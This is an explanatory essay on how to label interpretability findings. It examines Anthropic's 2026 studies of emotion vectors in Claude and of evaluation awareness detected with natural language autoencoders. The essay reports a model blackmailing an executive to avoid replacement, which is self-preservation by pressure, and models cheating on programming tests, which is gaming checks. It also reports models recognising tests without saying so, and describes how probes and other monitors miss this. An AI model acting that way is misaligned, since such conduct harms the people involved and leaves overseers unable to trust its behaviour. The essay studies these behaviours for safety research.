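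*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* (attributing human traits to animals and denying them) argues that the research community benefits when people with opposing biases compete, so individual researchers can follow their own hunches. This is a reason to let some interpreters start from rich labels and others from lean ones, but it does not make either kind of label more probable.

The consequences of a mistake also matter when choosing a default. Suppose there is a 10 percent probability that a feature represents an intention to deceive. In a safety check, acting on the label wastes 1 hour if it is wrong, and ignoring it wastes 50 hours if it is right. We should act on it, because the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 hours if we act and 0.1 × 50 = 5 hours if we don't. In a reference work, printing the label as fact might waste 20 hours if it is wrong, and leaving it out might waste 1 hour if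 it is right. The expected losses are then 18 hours and 0.1 hours, so we should leave it out. These losses change how we should use the label, but they are not evidence about what the feature represents, and the probability is 10 percent in both cases.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that the standard of evidence for animal sentience should depend on the consequences for the animals' welfare. He would protect an entire order of animals if at least one species in it showed one credible sign of sentience. Michael Woodruff thinks this standard is too weak and would require many more independent signs. Rachael Brown thinks it is too strong, because several weak signs that point the same way might together be enough. All three could agree on how probable it is that an animal is sentient and still disagree about when to protect it. Similarly, two people could assign the same probability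 to a rich label for a feature, and one could reasonably act on it while the other waits for more evidence.

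## Two applied cases: emotions and awareness of being tested

In spring 2026, Anthropic published two studies that describe its own models in psychological terms. One found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for emotions such as "desperate". The other concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognises a test without mentioning it. Both are easily read as claims about what the model feels or believes, the strongest of the four claims a label can be used to make, so we need to check how much of this reading the experiments support.

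### From stories to emotion vectors

With default labels, researchers find a feature first and then look for words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, worked in the opposite order. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and looked for a direction for each:

1. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and circumstances.
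2. The researchers averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, and then over all the stories for one emotion. We can call the result $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_e$.
3. They subtracted $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, the average over all emotions, which removes what the stories have in common.
4. They found the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough of them to cover half the variance there, and removed these from the vector.

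If the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are the directions from the last step, the vector for an emotion is

$$\mathbf{v}_e = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^\top)(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_e - \bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

For example, suppose there are only two dimensions, the difference between the averages is (3, 4), and neutral text varies mainly along (1, 0). Removing the part of the difference along (1, 0) leaves an emotion vector of (0, 4). The researchers added this step because the vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, but their main findings also held without it.

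The label is fixed from the start here, so the main risk is that the vector reflects something else that the stories for an emotion have in common. Stories about desperate people probably mention debts and deadlines often, and "bankrupt" is one of the five tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most.

### Wording, mood and danger

The vectors were strongly active on ordinary text that showed the matching emotion. They also responded to prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. For instance, activity on the "afraid" vector rose when a user wrote that their phone was almost dead and someone was breaking in.

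Sofroniew and colleagues changed a single number in a prompt to check that the vectors did not simply follow the wording. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking either 1000 or 8000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the doses. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was much more active for 8000 mg, a life-threatening dose. The user expresses only pleasure in both versions, so the vector was not following the wording or the user's stated mood.

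This is good evidence that the label "terrified" fits, but the dosage test cannot rule out that the vector stands for danger, since a larger overdose is also more dangerous. We could distinguish terror from danger with two stories, one about someone terrified of a harmless spider and another about a bomb-disposal expert calmly doing a routine job. A vector for terror should be more active on the spider story, and a vector for danger on the bomb story.

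### Effects on preferences

If the model uses what the vectors represent, the vectors should affect its choices. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud the elderly, and had the model choose between each pair in both orders, 4,032 choices in all. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, using the rating system from chess. A higher score means that the model chooses the activity more often.

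They then measured how active each vector was while the model read about an activity. The "blissful" vector's activity correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74. These correlations alone are weak evidence that the model uses the vectors. Anthropic trains its models to avoid harmful tasks, so a vector that only distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones would also correlate with preference.

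The steering experiment is more informative. The researchers added a vector while the model read about half of the activities, but not while it read the rest. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen over another would then be chosen 77 percent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 percent of the time with the "hostile" one.

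The added vector was half as long as a typical activation, so this was strong steering, like Anthropic's experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But the researchers repeated the experiment with 35 vectors and found that each one's steering effect closely matched its original correlation with the model's preferences (r = 0.85). Vectors whose ordinary activity went with a preference tended to change it when added, which links the effects of steering to what the vectors do normally.

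However, the agreement does not show that the model uses 35 different contents. The emotion vectors differ most along a line from unpleasant to pleasant. If only a vector's position on that line affected preferences, the correlation could be just as high. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) studies this simpler content directly in open-weight models, using a single vector for pleasant versus unpleasant, with random directions as controls.

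### Blackmail and cheating

More specific contents are needed to explain what happened in another set of experiments. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. (The researchers could not use the final version, because it recognised the scenario as a test too often to ever blackmail anyone.) They steered with vectors only a tenth as strong as in the preference experiment:

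| Vector | Blackmail when added | Blackmail when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

The same two vectors affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated in about 5 percent of runs when the researchers strongly subtracted the "desperate" vector and in about 70 percent when they strongly added it.

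"Unpleasant" does not predict this pattern, because adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. In the programming task that the researchers describe in detail, the model with added "desperate" cheated without any visible sign of emotion in its text. If the content were an instruction to write like a desperate person, the tone should have changed.

The "desperate" vector was active when a programming test kept failing, when the model noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget, and while it planned the blackmail. The label explains something that a list of effects does not, because it connects these situations and leads us to expect similar shortcuts in each, and the opposite effect from "calm".

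Some of the other labels matched the model's behavior less well. Adding a little of "angry" increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, apparently because strong anger led the model to expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model showed fewer moral reservations, which may explain the increase. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results. If strong anger disrupts planning, it should also make the model worse at other tasks that need a plan, which would be worth testing.

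### Whose emotion a vector represents

Sofroniew and colleagues attribute to the model the emotion concept that is relevant at a particular token, whoever the emotion belongs to, and they tested this in several ways. Saying "the model is desperate" would instead suggest a state that belongs to the assistant and lasts for some time.

They first wrote prompts in which the user's mood should differ from that of the reply, such as a user complaining that the last answer was useless. They compared the vectors' values at the end of the user's message with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets were almost unrelated (r = 0.11), and the values at the colon predicted the emotion in the reply better (0.87) than those at the end of the message (0.59). The same vectors therefore tracked the user's emotion at one token and that of the assistant's planned reply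 a few tokens later.

The vectors' activation also depended on which character the text was referring to. When a text described one person as calm and another as, for example, angry, the activation of the vector for a person's emotion rose again in later layers each time the text referred back to that person.

The researchers then looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker had, using dialogues in which the speaker sometimes hid the emotion or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 39 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. From the accuracy figures alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that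 the assistant has a lasting mood.

They also computed separate emotion vectors for the current speaker and the other person in a conversation. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, so the model distinguishes between the two roles. But the vector for the assistant's emotion during its own turns was very similar to the one for the human's emotion during theirs, and relabeling the human and assistant as "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The researchers found no direction used only for the assistant.

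A lasting state may still exist in a form these methods miss. A model can use attention to access earlier tokens, so it could retrieve the relevant emotion when needed without keeping it active. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that persistence may therefore be a poor test of emotion in such a system, although emotions normally persist in people.

They call what they found "functional emotions". By this they mean that the model's representations of emotion concepts produce behaviour like that of a person under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. They argue that even if the model is only simulating a character, what it uses to simulate characters also determines what it does, because it does its work by playing the assistant.

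Parsimony supports the choice of label because a single content, the emotion relevant at the current token, covers users, fictional people and the assistant. Adding a second content for the assistant's own mood would explain nothing more in these experiments. The experiments did not test whether the model has feelings, so this argument does not justify using Morgan's canon to deny that it has them.

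Other researchers have found a similar arrangement of emotions in smaller models. In Claude, the main axis of variation among the vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (its valence). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two open-weight models, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) makes the comparison in a model not trained as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this result, since even simple word vectors might show the same arrangement. The replications make it less likely that the arrangement is peculiar to Claude, but they are much weaker evidence that other models use such vectors when they cheat or blackmail.

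### Turning an activation into text

Emotion vectors only let researchers check for emotions they have already thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no list of concepts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only these passages and tries to rebuild the activation.

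If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $V(\mathbf{h})$ the text and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h}))\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several texts for an activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that led to smaller errors. Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained,

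$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the share would be 0.70. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model and then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely reduced the variance explained.

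The first stage also influences the wording of the texts. The prompt for the summaries instructed Claude to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. When an NLA's text refers to the model's thoughts, some of that vocabulary probably comes from this prompt.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a related method in *Activation Oracles*. They trained language models to answer questions about activations, using questions with known answers, such as which instructions a model had received or which words came next. They then applied these oracles to models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

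The question put to an oracle can also suggest the answer. If we ask whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" because we asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10 percent. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that oracles are often vague and are hard to evaluate because of text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that text. Such an answer would not show what the model had concluded from the text. Their improved training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

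### False details and reliable themes

NLA texts contain many false statements about what the model has just read. If the model reads a passage about a Korean dynasty, the text might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about themes were true more often than specific details, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They advise reading the texts for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

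Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the statements in the explanations. In one case, the source gives a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation, from an NLA for the model Qwen, correctly says that the passage is about someone's real name but offers three different names, all wrong. The explanations as a whole were still informative, since a language model that read only the explanation could pick the true continuation out of ten at least 96 percent of the time.

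Anthropic found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false statements and bad writing both increased as reconstruction improved, probably because a false detail can still help the reconstructor. A wrong name points it toward names, and the loss cannot penalise the mistake separately.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general objection. They imagine an explanation that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, a false account of what the state does could replace the part about softening bad news without changing the reconstruction. Good reconstruction shows that a text identifies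 the activation, but not that it correctly describes the activation's role. An early experiment by Chalnev, discussed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is consistent with this. Explanations from a similar system picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

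Omissions from an explanation are also weak evidence. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A text that narrows this to "east or west" is informative, but the average of the two directions is still zero. The reconstructor's best estimate therefore doesn't improve, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found ways to reduce some of these problems. They added a short final stage of training that used a language model to reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones, and the explanations became considerably more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague. They also found that with longer training, explanations became less likely to mention how the model being explained had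 solved a maths problem, even while reconstruction kept improving.

### Editing an explanation

One way to test an explanation is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen the rhyme. The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. This worked about half the time. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though some of the lines were incoherent.

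The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into an edit with the right effect, but it is weaker evidence that the original text was correct. This is because a vector that means "more mouse, less rabbit" might produce the same rhyme even at a token where the model had no plan.

A second experiment addresses part of this worry. A system prompt revealed that the model, Opus 4.6, would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and applying the resulting difference to the model made odd numbers much more common, although the edit didn't specify an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the NLA had captured a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same edit would also affect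 a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward certain outputs. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the even answers through Anthropic's public service.

### Measuring awareness that nobody can observe

During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, NLA texts sometimes mentioned that the model was being tested when the model itself had not mentioned it. In a blackmail scenario, one text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check such statements against the model's beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned them into a measure and tested whether it behaves as it should.

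For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an NLA text for each. A language model graded the texts, and the transcript counted as "aware" if any one of them referred to a benchmark or test. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent. They then made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with transcripts from actual users. The measure was higher on many of the evaluations.
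- **Steering.** They built a vector from prompts that announce a test and matched prompts that do not. Adding it raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. The measure stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

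The measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in the text it wrote.

The 5 percent threshold came from real coding sessions, where the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts. Both of these were conversations about designing evaluations, so even the apparent errors made sense. But 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation just above 5 percent may not differ from ordinary use. Checking 50 tokens also magnifies rare mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, it would flag

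$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts.

The measure also misses some cases where the model is aware of being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, and even the texts for tokens right beside such a remark often did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it only for comparisons. A score of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

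### Rivals to "believes it is being tested"

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state of the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they object that a state representing a benchmark's format, or how artificial a prompt is, would pass the same checks. Some texts that the grader counted as showing awareness support this objection. "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" name well-known benchmarks, but a model could recognise a benchmark's style without believing it is being tested, just as a person can recognise the style of an exam question while doing homework.

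Another possible explanation is that the awareness of being tested belongs to the verbalizer rather than the model being studied, which resembles the question of whose emotion a vector represents. The verbalizer is itself a copy of Opus 4.6 and was trained on text about the same benchmarks. It might detect "blackmail, deadline, convenient affair" in the activation and infer on its own that this is a test. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues acknowledge that it could make inferences beyond what the activation contains.

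| Possible content | How it fits the three comparisons | A test that could separate it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt looks like a benchmark | Real use mostly lacks the format, and realistic rewriting removes it | Put genuine requests from users into exam format |
| The situation is contrived | Rewriting makes it less contrived | Use an implausible story that is clearly just a story |
| None, because the verbalizer guesses | It has less to guess from after rewriting | Check whether the model's own behaviour changes along with the measure |

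Steering is the best evidence against the first rival explanation, because the researchers built the vector from prompts that announce a test, not from prompts in exam format. Steering shows that the verbalizer can report this content when someone adds it, but it is less certain that the same content was there before.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report evidence from the UK AI Security Institute that does not depend on a verbalizer. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.5. It raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. This is what we would expect if Opus 4.6 often recognises tests without saying so. The evidence is not conclusive, because the follow-up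 question may have prompted Opus 4.6 to notice clues it had missed before.

Donnelly's group tried to create the missing ground truth. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's earlier activations, using ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. None was reliably better than chance. They did not test NLAs. All the methods they tested were built using the model before its extra training, so the symbol may depend on something those methods could not have learned.

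Their results also show how hard it is to separate awareness from format. The model produced the symbol on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5 percent of harmful requests from a safety test called HarmBench. When its instructions stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the figure for HarmBench rose to 94.3 percent. The model's use of the symbol therefore depends partly on the idea of a test, but without being told, the model mostly produced it on tests that look like exams.

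*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in other open models. Probes could separate tests from real use, but a prompt's probe score had almost no relation to whether the model's output mentioned being tested. The rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and mostly no better than for random directions. The probes may have detected a difference between datasets that the models never treated as a sign of testing. But the correlation would also be low if models often recognise tests without mentioning them.

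### What the awareness label explains

Anthropic's three comparisons show how the measure responds to changes in the model's situation, but not that the model acts differently because it recognises a test. According to Donnelly and colleagues, other experiments on this question have had mixed results. Some researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by steering their awareness of tests, with effects that varied in size and direction. Others added or removed remarks about testing in a model's reasoning and found at most small effects on its answers.

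An explanation should also help us predict what a model will do when circumstances change. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests this by giving a language model a transcript and a claim about how the target model would respond to an altered prompt. Some of the language models making these predictions could also use tools that read the target's activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that, on average, none of these tools, including NLAs, made the predictions better than they were with the transcript alone.

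NLAs can do better when the text reveals little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor a model that others had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in how its answers were scored. With an NLA, the auditor could find the cause without searching the training data, which auditors with SAEs had not reliably managed. Bazzani and Mossing found that the small model Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from NLA texts about its own activations than from the essay itself. Results like these justify using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, but they do not confirm a particular hypothesis about belief.

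Parsimony does not settle which reading is right either, although "looks like a benchmark" assumes less than "believes it is being tested". For now, we can attribute to the model a state that distinguishes test-like situations from others, which both readings imply, and leave open whether it believes it is being tested. A safety team could still reasonably act on the stronger reading, since a model that behaves well only in tests would be dangerous.

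### Why attitudes need behavioural evidence

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model cannot by itself show that it has a belief, desire or intention. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide action and can be fairly consistent, so a probe may not be able to tell them apart. Philosophers distinguish them by how they change. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.

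We can apply this to Opus 4.6, although Friedman and Duede do not. Suppose the model treats a medical scenario as a test. We could add evidence that the scenario is real, such as believable hospital records, or we could leave the evidence alone and raise the stakes, so that a mistake would kill a patient if the scenario were real. If the model believes it is in a test, the records should weaken that belief and the higher stakes should not affect it. If it has only accepted that it is in a test, raising the stakes might be enough to make it treat the patient as real. Anthropic's realistic rewrites changed the evidence, but none of its three comparisons changed only the stakes.

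Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with behaviour in varied conditions, including different instructions, prompts, tools and conversation histories. In an example they take from neuroscience, scientists studied fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields by applying signals to the whole fish. The scientists realised that prey produces much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

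The emotion study comes closer to this standard than the awareness study. It tested whether "desperate" and "calm" have suitable effects in different circumstances by linking the same vectors to blackmail, cheating, flattery and choices between activities. The results support attributing to the model a state that influences behaviour much as desperation does in people. However, the study looked for a lasting mood and did not find one, which is a reason not to call this state the assistant's own desperation.

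Behaviour is a less reliable guide to whether a model is aware of being tested. A model that recognises a test may hide that it has done so, or behave well because it has. Friedman and Duede admit that behavioural research has to allow for such strategies. To find out whether a model would act differently if it thought nobody was testing it, researchers could suppress the internal state they suspect is test awareness and leave the prompt unchanged. If the model then blackmails more often, they would still need to check that the edit had not just made it more reckless. They could, for example, repeat the edit in ordinary conversations where the model has no reason to suspect a test.
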